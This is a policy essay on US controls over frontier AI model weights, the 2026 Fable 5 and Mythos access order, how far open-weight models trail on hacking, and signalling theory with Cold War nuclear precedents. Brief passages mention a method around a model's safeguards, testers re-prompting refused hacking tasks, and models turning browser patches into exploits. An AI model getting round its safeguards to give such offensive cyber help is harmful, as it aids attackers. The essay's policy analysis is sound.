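The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the first of these controls in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for the weights of certain advanced closed models, alongside wider controls on chips. The framework drew on both framings, keeping a national lead and preventing proliferation. It quoted the 2018 export-control law, under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors", but mainly to justify giving companies until May 15 to comply. On the danger of the models, it cited an intelligence assessment that AI could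 support military and intelligence work, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, which are mostly government activities. The same assessment warned that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction", and the framework added a Department of Homeland Security finding that this applied to "both state and non-state actors".

A licence rule doesn't directly prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it. It could only stop a company from storing its weights where they would be easier to steal, such as a poorly protected data centre abroad. It also did not cover open-weight models.

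In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department justified the decision by saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This argument concerns business and, by implication, the American lead. Officials did not claim in that sentence that the danger from terrorists had been exaggerated, or say what should replace the control on weights.

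Thirteen months later the same administration went much further. On June 9, 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order covered use of the models as well as possession of their files. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to treat remote access to a model as an export.

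Reporters saw copies of Lutnick's private letter but described it differently. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reported that he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), by a Bloomberg reporter, said he gave no basis for the restrictions and merely cited the laws that allowed them. The accounts can both be right, because the regulation Lutnick invoked, as Mayer Brown explains, lets the department act when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. He may have been repeating the words he needed to use that power.

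Anthropic gave a different reason in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anyone who hears of such a method can use it, so this would be a worry about misuse in general. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. That phrase fits the nonproliferation framing but does not identify anyone whom officials feared.

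The official reason given in the letter concerned hostile governments. Published accounts mention neither terrorists nor staying ahead, so the reason fits neither framing exactly. Beijing would probably see it as closer to lead preservation, since the letter named China as a danger. The order's scope also fits counterterrorism poorly, because it covered an engineer in Canada but not an American criminal in Ohio.

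The way the dispute ended suggests that the concern was misuse. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of tricks that get around safeguards. These steps make a model harder for criminals and spies to abuse. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by the law firm Spencer Fane.

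The order may also have had a domestic motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Lawfare noted that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. If the order was partly meant to punish Anthropic, it is poor evidence of American aims towards China, but officials in Beijing are no better placed than anyone else to know whether it was.

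Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence and whether open-weight models that anyone could still use had the same ability.

### When a state steals the weights

Even setting aside open weights, the nonproliferation case has a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues accept security that would not stop a great power, because they expect deterrence to restrain great powers. But if a state steals a model anyway, deterrence does not keep terrorists from getting it from that state.

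American companies could respond by making their security strong enough to keep out China as well, which Aschenbrenner wanted for other reasons. The other response is to care about how well China guards the models it holds, including any it has stolen. Nunn–Lugar is a precedent for helping a former enemy secure dangerous material, but Russia had not stolen that material from the United States, and no American politician is likely to propose helping China protect stolen weights. Exchanging general security advice would be easier to defend.

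### When the weights are free

A terrorist has little reason to steal a model if a similar one is free to download, so the value of guarding weights against terrorists depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Several groups measured this gap in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Its researchers gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models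 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Estimates for general ability vary more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The most recent estimate, made on December 3 in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

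On most of these estimates, a gang that stole the best American model would be three to eight months ahead of a gang that waited for a free one. Those months help defenders against hacking, because software companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. But the free models are already dangerous. In one experiment in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

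The delay would help much less in biology. Amodei expects that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence would take years, so a few months' warning would not help much. However, AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter.

An average lag can also hide large differences in the most advanced capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July. They asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network,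 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. A thief with the best American weights that month could therefore have done things that no free model could. This weakens the objection while such a gap lasts.

Guarding weights would keep protecting against terrorists and criminals if developers of open models stopped publishing the most dangerous ones. In August Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay is short, and anyone with the weights can strip out the safeguards afterwards. Still, a Chinese company publicly accepted that some weights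 are risky to release.

Hendrycks and colleagues would make such restraint compulsory for models with the skills of an expert virologist. Without such a rule, guarding closed weights only delays terrorists from getting the same abilities, and the rule would achieve little unless China joined it. China would give up more than the United States, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American companies could keep selling access to closed models much as before.

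Washington has not set an example of guarding weights against terrorists. In August the White House completed its voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, possibly because the administration wants more American ones. Terrorists can download open-weight models, so a government worried mainly about terrorism would have started with those.

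## What theory says a rival can infer from a stated purpose

An official in Beijing has to judge Washington's aims by what Americans say and do, knowing that Americans might have reasons to mislead. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem since the 1950s. They mostly had armies and navies in mind, so anything their theories imply about model weights is an inference.

### The security dilemma

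In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. Between the wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may have meant it, but a navy big enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid another country's coast and stop its trade.

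Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons most useful for aggression. A fort is the clearest case of a defensive weapon, because it can't move into anyone else's territory.

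Guarding weights looks much like building a fort. A lock on an American data centre takes nothing that China already had, and a Chinese company could install the same lock without harming anyone in the United States. But Jervis also points out that criminals wear bulletproof vests and that Hitler built forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer invade. Although the forts could not attack anyone, they left Germany freer to threaten its other neighbours.

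Well-guarded weights could have a similar effect, since a government that is sure nobody can steal or sabotage its best hacking model may feel freer to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed escalation among the drawbacks of very strong security. Oscar Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who wants rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage should oppose SL5.

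Diplomats argued over the same ambiguity at the disarmament talks of the interwar years. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought that a weapon looked offensive to whoever it was pointed at. The French foreign minister concluded that a country's arms could be judged only by what it intended to do with them. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still clearly classify many weapons as offensive or defensive. If Simon's view holds for weight security, its stated purpose hardly matters, but Beijing has good reason to study what Americans say it is for if the French view holds instead.

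Jervis describes how a state can judge a rival's intentions without relying on its words, by looking for actions a peaceful state would have no reason to take. Taking over a port or railway with no commercial value causes more alarm than taking over a profitable one. Having more arms than defence seems to require also causes alarm. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Fear Factor*, Charles Glaser (2024) gives the example of the Obama administration moving more forces to East Asia. The Chinese believed that the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, so they took the increase as a hostile act.

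By this test, Beijing would be suspicious of any security stronger than is needed to stop terrorists. But Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how much they frighten others. A Chinese official who thinks of his country's hacking as routine espionage may see no innocent reason for SL5, even though the reason will be obvious to an American engineer who has spent months trying to keep those hackers out.

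### Acts that can reassure a rival

Glaser writes in Foreign Affairs that analysts usually sort hostile-looking states into greedy ones, which want more than they have, and insecure ones, which fear attack. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state and to avoid frightening an insecure one. A government can avoid frightening a state by choosing defensive strategies, showing restraint unilaterally, or negotiating limits. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to largely forgo missile defences, which would have threatened each side's ability to retaliate. However, Glaser argues that many states are both greedy and insecure. Restraint towards them is risky, because they may take it for weakness.

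Restraint changes a rival's mind only if it is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take. Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's reasoning as a game between two states, each of which either cooperates or defects. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 0 if both defect, and −1 if the other exploits its cooperation. A hostile state gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 for mutual cooperation. Neither state knows which kind it is facing.

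Suppose a benign state thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is benign too. If it cooperates, it has a 30% chance of gaining 2 and a 70% chance of losing 1, for an average of −0.1. If it defects, it averages 0.3. It therefore defects, and two benign states end up in a conflict neither wanted. On these payoffs, cooperation becomes worthwhile only when trust reaches 50%.

Kydd's solution is to play twice and treat the first round as a test. A hostile state might cooperate in the first round so that it can exploit its partner in the second. With trust at 30%, it gains an average of 0.6 times the second round's stakes by doing this, but loses an amount equal to the first round's stakes. It therefore has no reason to pretend once the first round's stakes are more than 0.6 times the second's. A benign state loses less by cooperating, so it can accept the risk until the first round's stakes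 reach 1.5 times the second's. Between those limits, cooperating in the first round proves that a state is benign. With trust at only 10%, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25, so very distrustful states have to start with small stakes and set them within a narrow range.

Some range always exists, so Kydd believes benign states can always find a suitable signal. However, people who played the game in a laboratory cooperated less often than his model predicts. Offensive realists, who think fear drives states to compete whatever their aims, doubt that real governments can find signals of the right size. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that reassurance is hard when defence has the advantage, because all states then adopt defences and only a large concession shows that a state is benign. This fits weight security well, because Washington would lock up its models whether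 it feared only terrorists or wanted to dominate China.

A rival may also be unsure which issue an act of cooperation is about. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives this as one reason it is harder to convince a rival of good intentions than of a willingness to fight. If Washington warned Beijing about a terrorist plot to steal a model, the warning would show that Washington opposes terrorists, which Beijing hardly doubted. Beijing would learn much less about whether Washington wanted to hold China back.

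### Why words alone reveal less

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker loses nothing by making, so a speaker with hostile aims could make it too. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon explained why a rival should ignore it. In his model, a state can announce what it would fight to keep before its rival decides how much to take from it. If some announcement made the rival take less, the state would always make it, whether or not it was true. The rival knows this, so it takes as much as it would have if the state had said nothing.

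Fearon was writing about threats, but his argument also applies to reassurance. If Beijing relaxed whenever Americans talked about terrorists, even an American government that wanted to hold China back would talk about terrorists, and Beijing would soon stop finding such talk reassuring.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signals that can make a government's words more believable. One is sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops. The other is tying hands, where leaders make a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. Tying hands would be difficult here because a president who promised to keep weights from terrorists would not lose votes by also keeping them from China.

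Hostile statements can be informative even when no action backs them. In 1876 Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany delicately replied that it might not stay neutral. From then on the Russians expected Germany to support Austria. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains that they believed the reply because a state that reveals hostile intentions gives its rival a reason to arm, look for allies or strike first, so a state that isn't serious will usually keep quiet. An American official who announces that the United States must stay ahead of China runs a similar risk, because China may speed up in response, and a government that cared only about terrorists would have little reason to take that risk.

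Reassuring words may do even less good when states are unsure about the technology itself. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) modelled two countries that each have slightly imprecise information about whether it pays to attack first. Even if each is certain that the other is peaceful, and that the other knows it is peaceful too, there is always a doubt further along this chain of beliefs, which is enough to make both defect. Letting one country speak first does not help, even if it can choose from any finite number of messages. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström had earlier found that talk could make cooperation more likely, but in their model the countries were unsure about each other's costs of arming. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, since nobody in either capital knows how decisive a lead would be.

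A sincere statement also covers only what a government wants now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney's essay applying Fearon's theory to superintelligence, gives most weight to commitment problems, in which states cannot reach a deal because neither can bind itself to keep it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would restrain it once it had overwhelming superiority. He thinks one possibility is to build American AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments, but Washington may not want to constrain itself that much.

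### A worked example

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Evidence matters more when it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that Washington fears only misuse and a 70% chance that it wants to keep a lead. If Washington fears only misuse, it would use nonproliferation language 90% of the time. If it wants to keep a lead, it would use that language 70% of the time, because it sounds better, and would talk openly about staying ahead the other 30%.

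Out of 100 such situations, Washington would fear only misuse in 30 and would use nonproliferation language in 27 of those. It would want a lead in the other 70 and would use the same language in 49. Washington would therefore fear only misuse in about 36% of the cases where Beijing heard nonproliferation language (27 of 76) and in 12.5% of the cases where Beijing heard lead-preservation language (3 of 24).

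The same method works for an act that requires some sacrifice, such as letting Chinese inspectors check that American security rules do what officials claim. The table uses an assumed 60% chance that Washington would do this if it feared misuse, and a 10% chance if it sought a lead.

| What Beijing observes | Chance if Washington fears only misuse | Chance if Washington wants a lead | Beijing's belief that Washington fears only misuse (starting at 30%) |
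|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation language | 90% | 70% | About 36% |
| Lead-preservation language | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| No costly act, although one was possible | 40% | 90% | 16% |

Reassuring words raise Beijing's trust by about 6 percentage points, while hostile words lower it by almost three times as much. After one independent statement of each kind, its trust would be about 16%, and offsetting one hostile statement would take five reassuring ones. Even that is optimistic, because a government that repeats itself isn't providing new evidence. Cooperation in Yoder and Haynes's game requires 50% trust, so only the costly act would change what Beijing does.

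This conclusion assumes that Washington would usually talk about terrorists whether it wanted to keep its lead or prevent proliferation. If a lead-seeking Washington boasted about its lead 80% of the time, nonproliferation language would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington's goal was nonproliferation from 30% to 66%. American politicians often boasted about the lead in 2026, so Beijing might learn more than the example suggests from a president who avoided such talk.

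The damage from hostile language depends on how rarely a government that fears misuse would use it. Such a government might talk about beating China because Congress will fund that. If it did so 25% of the time, and a government seeking a lead did so 30% of the time, hearing such talk would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington fears misuse only to 26%. Trager's argument has the same limitation, since a politician thinking about voters at home may not consider how Beijing will react.

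The example also assumes that Washington has only one of the two motives for guarding weights. Glaser's point about mixed motives applies to the United States as much as to its rivals, and many American documents give both reasons. Beijing could believe that Washington wants to keep weights from terrorists, conclude that it also wants to keep China behind, and be no less worried than before. For this me-too reassurance to work, Washington would have to say something believable about its lead over China.

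### What each purpose predicts in practice

Beijing can also compare what Americans say with what they do. The predictions in this table follow from the logic of each framing, and the ones about staff and open weights are pure inference.

| Practice | If the aim is to keep a lead | If the aim is nonproliferation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thieves the defences are built for | Chinese intelligence services above all, so SL4 or SL5 | Terrorists, gangs and disgruntled insiders, so roughly SL3 | AI may give gangs the skills of a spy service, and a state may lose what it steals |
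| Nationality rules for staff (inference) | Exclude or closely watch Chinese nationals and people with relatives in China | Check everyone for debts, grievances and extremist ties, with little regard to nationality | Spies can threaten an employee's relatives, whatever the employer's own aim |
| America's own open-weight releases (inference) | Encourage those that win users from Chinese models, and hold back those that would help China catch up | Hold back any that could help a small group do great harm, even if American companies lose business | Officials may disagree about how dangerous a model is |
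| Willingness to include China | Low, because better Chinese security does nothing for the lead | High, because terrorists could also steal from a Chinese company | Washington may want China included but doubt that it can verify Chinese promises |

The security level is probably the least useful of these clues, and nationality rules are more revealing. Open-weight policy is revealing only in certain cases. If Washington stopped a company from publishing a model far ahead of anything in China, either aim would explain the decision. Blocking a dangerous model would reveal more if Chinese labs could already match it but had not published an equivalent. The block would do little to preserve a lead, and American companies would lose users, so a government seeking a lead would be unlikely to insist on it.

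Including China comes closest to a costly signal. A government that wanted China to stay behind would not want to help Chinese companies secure their models, or to give up measures that Beijing objected to in return for cooperation. But the offer would have to involve some real sacrifice, because a Washington seeking to keep its lead would give up very little by inviting China to a conference or proposing terms it knew Beijing would refuse.

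### How framing changes policy at home

A stated purpose may change what a government can do, as well as give a clue to what it already wants. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in a 1998 book that people can turn an issue into a matter of survival, a process called securitisation. Someone with authority declares that something threatens the existence of a nation or another group. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take extraordinary measures that would normally be politically impossible. Lead-preservation language could therefore change American policy even if nobody in Beijing ever heard it.

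The political scientist Nathan Sears applied this idea to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. In the cases he studied, some people described the danger as one to humanity and called for mutual restraint, while others described it as one to their own nation and called for strength. Sears found that efforts to deal with the danger tended to fail when the great powers adopted the national version, as happened with the early attempt to put atomic energy under international control. Governments did better with the hole in the ozone layer and, to some extent, with biological weapons.

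Critics have used Sears's work against Aschenbrenner's case for keeping an American lead. One critic counts 31 mentions of national security in *Situational Awareness* and six of humanity. The critic also says it mostly treats China as the existential threat, with much less attention to superintelligence itself. These critics fear that once Americans accept that national survival depends on winning, they will see a pause for safety as surrender. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the country could slow down without falling behind, but his language may make slowing down politically harder.

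This gives Beijing a reason to take hostile words seriously even when the speaker doesn't mean them. A senator might talk about beating China only to fund security at AI companies. The money would still create offices and careers devoted to beating China, and later officials would inherit them. China's reaction could have a similar effect. Trager cites Jervis's argument that when one state professes hostility, the other's response can make it worthwhile for the first to take hostile steps it had never planned.

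Sears's cases cannot show that the language caused the failures. Governments may talk about national survival when their interests already conflict badly, as American and Soviet interests did in 1946. Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was also much easier than giving up the atomic bomb. The nonproliferation framing is also not quite the same as Sears's appeal to humanity. It leaves room for cooperation with China, but a government can also use fear of terrorists to justify extraordinary measures, such as surveillance or tracking other countries' chips.

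### The realist reply

Many realists would regard most of this as a distraction. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost always makes them compete for the means to protect themselves. On this view, Beijing should look at how many chips the United States has and what its models can do, and largely ignore what Americans say the chips and models are for. Even if a president sincerely fears only terrorists, a successor will inherit the same data centres within a few years. If this is right, Beijing will react to a given security measure in much the same way under either framing.

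Glaser is a realist too, but thinks that what states know about each other's motives is essential to the theory. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, Glaser (2003) points out that Western Europe and Japan were not arming against the United States, although it was far stronger than either. He thinks this was because they were confident that it had no hostile intentions toward them. China was more suspicious of American goals and was building up its forces. It would be hard to explain by capabilities alone why American power worried China so much more than it worried France.

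Glaser also discusses another explanation, that American power after the Cold War was so great that other states may have thought it pointless to compete. But that would not explain why China did more to compete than Europe did, unless disputes such as the one over Taiwan made the difference. Glaser also concedes that realism has less to offer on terrorists and other non-state actors, because scholars designed it to explain relations between states. Realists may therefore be better at predicting how Beijing will respond to American strength than at predicting whether it will cooperate against a criminal gang.

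A rival also finds it harder to ignore a stated purpose when capabilities are difficult to see. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not how good an unreleased model is or who has access to its weights. Better security makes both harder to find out, so Beijing would have to rely more on what Americans chose to tell it, including their reasons for secrecy.

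## How China read nuclear nonproliferation

In the 1960s American leaders asked the world to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and China's leaders had to judge the Americans' motives. Washington has since declassified many of its papers from those years, so historians can compare Beijing's suspicions with what American officials said in private.

### The test ban of 1963

On July 25, 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground. China had started its programme in 1955 and lost Soviet help in 1959, and to comply with the treaty it would have had to hold its first test underground.

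On July 31 the Chinese government denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*. State media had already used President Kennedy's televised speech on the treaty as evidence that it was meant to protect an American advantage. A Chinese broadcast of July 29 said Kennedy had explained that the treaty would help maintain American nuclear capabilities, according to *'Nuclear Blackmail'*, a press agency report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Kennedy had good reason to make that argument at home, since the Senate had to approve the treaty and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had opposed a test ban.

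The Chinese government proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the first steps it wanted, including closing foreign military bases, creating nuclear-free zones and ending all tests, even underground. Governments would also have stopped exporting or importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them. China was therefore willing to endorse a nonproliferation rule on paper, as part of a package that would have required far greater concessions from the existing nuclear powers than from China. The ministry's present-day summary leaves out the word "fraud".

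Better American wording would probably not have persuaded China to sign the test ban treaty, because Beijing had rejected the idea of a test ban almost two years before the treaty existed. Mao told the Politburo in 1956 that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing", as Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, a collection of declassified documents. By October 1961 the army's chief of staff was saying that China would not let a test ban "cheat" it out of a nuclear arsenal. The foreign minister had also argued that war would become less likely if more countries had the bomb.

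### What American officials were planning

Beijing was largely right about the treaty's aim. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), the fullest history of the episode, quotes Kennedy telling the National Security Council in January 1963 that the primary purpose of the treaty talks was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". A day later Averell Harriman, who later negotiated the treaty, wrote to Kennedy that once Washington and Moscow had an agreement they could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

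In June, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told a White House meeting that the Chinese could be handled with Soviet help, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities", which Burr takes to mean a bombing. In July, Kennedy instructed Harriman to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

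On July 31, the day of China's statement, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage to the Chinese programme. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack as well. By then Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, had come to Washington to propose raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly that far without being shot down, and the two governments set up a group to study the idea.

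The State Department publicly dismissed the charge that Washington and Moscow were colluding against China's programme. *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, another agency report in Papers Past, reports that a spokesman called it propaganda and said American policy was to prevent the proliferation of atomic arms. That was the policy, but the statement concealed how much of it was about China. In December Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Canada's foreign minister that American interest in a nonproliferation agreement was "95%" because of China.

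Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the case against a strike in April 1964. He argued that an attack might miss important sites, would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. He also expected China to portray it as an attempt to keep non-white countries permanently inferior in military power. But he thought other countries might tolerate the use of force if the world first agreed treaties on nonproliferation and the production of nuclear material, and China openly flouted them. He doubted that such treaties could come in time, but a Chinese official who suspected that nonproliferation agreements could become a pretext for war would have been right that an American official had described that option in writing.

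On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided it would be better to let China test than to attack unprovoked and alone. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

The collusion charge was therefore only partly right. The Soviet Union helped write agreements that would isolate China, and its foreign minister acknowledged to Kennedy that a nonproliferation agreement would make China's position "more difficult and delicate". But Soviet leaders rejected every known American approach about attacking or threatening China's nuclear programme.

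Beijing did not have the minutes of White House meetings, but it had good grounds for suspicion. Kennedy told a press conference on August 1, 1963 that he would like to take steps to make a nuclear-armed China less likely. That autumn Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to the president, wrote that Kennedy's circle had agreed to stop China "by whatever means". Beijing's suspicion was correct, but this is weak evidence that it judged American motives well, because a government determined to build a bomb would have denounced the treaty even if Washington's motives had been pure.

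American officials also sincerely feared proliferation. Robert Johnson listed as one benefit of destroying the Chinese plants that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. In 1961 Rusk vetoed a colleague's plan to help India test a device before China did, warning that it would start the United States "down a jungle path from which I see no exit". By November 1964, however, Rusk could imagine situations in which it would be desirable for Japan or India to have nuclear weapons, according to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*. Washington wanted both to stop proliferation and to hold China back. These aims led to the same policies while China was the next country likely to get the bomb, and differed only when officials considered letting China's neighbours have the bomb too.

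### The treaty of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divided its members into two groups. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and agreed to accept international inspections.

The day after the UN General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968, *People's Daily* called it "a big plot and a big fraud" and said the United States and the Soviet Union meant to use it to keep a nuclear monopoly. *Peking Review* (1968) published the article in English. *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper, so the article is state media rather than a government statement, but it is unlikely to have contradicted the leadership on a subject this important.

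Along with its insults, *People's Daily* made some specific objections. The nuclear powers could keep making weapons and adding bases, and had not promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. Those countries would give up a means of self-defence and accept limits even on peaceful uses of atomic energy. The newspaper quoted a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while common people may not light lamps. It also warned that American and Soviet offers of nuclear protection to India and others would surround China with hostile states. As in 1963, it used American statements as evidence. American leaders had called the treaty the "child" of cooperation with Moscow, and the newspaper treated this as a confession.

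By then China had the bomb, and the 1967 cut-off date put it among the countries that could keep their weapons. The rule would have preserved China's privilege, so its rejection is hard to explain as simple self-interest in building weapons. China was presenting itself as a leader of poorer countries against both superpowers, and it had no say in the negotiations. The government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971.

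### Why China joined in 1992

When China joined the treaty on March 9, 1992, the text was the same one that *People's Daily* had called a fraud. It still lacked the promise China had wanted from the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. The explanation for China's reversal must therefore lie in changes in China or in the world around it.

Because China had its own weapons, it had to give up little to join the treaty. But that had been true for 24 years, so at most it explains why joining was easy, not why China joined in 1992. China also became less isolated between 1963 and 1992. Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971 and in 1984 joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty.

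In *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, the historian Xin Zhan (2022) emphasises China's international standing, linking its early hostility to the treaty to its opposition to superpower dominance, and its accession to its rising status after the Cold War, when arms control became a way of dealing with other major powers. The timing fits this account. France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside. China followed in August, when it was also trying to repair its reputation after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would attach no conditions to its signature (Los Angeles Times, *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*).

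Chinese state media prefer to say that China came to share the treaty's purpose. The state broadcaster CGTN, in *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, says that China considered the treaty a conspiracy in the 1970s and realised in the 1980s that it was good for world peace. This is plausible, since a country with nuclear weapons benefits when its neighbours have none, but China's exports suggest that any such conviction was weak in 1992. A Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1990s. In 1996, under American pressure, China finally promised not to help nuclear plants outside international inspection.

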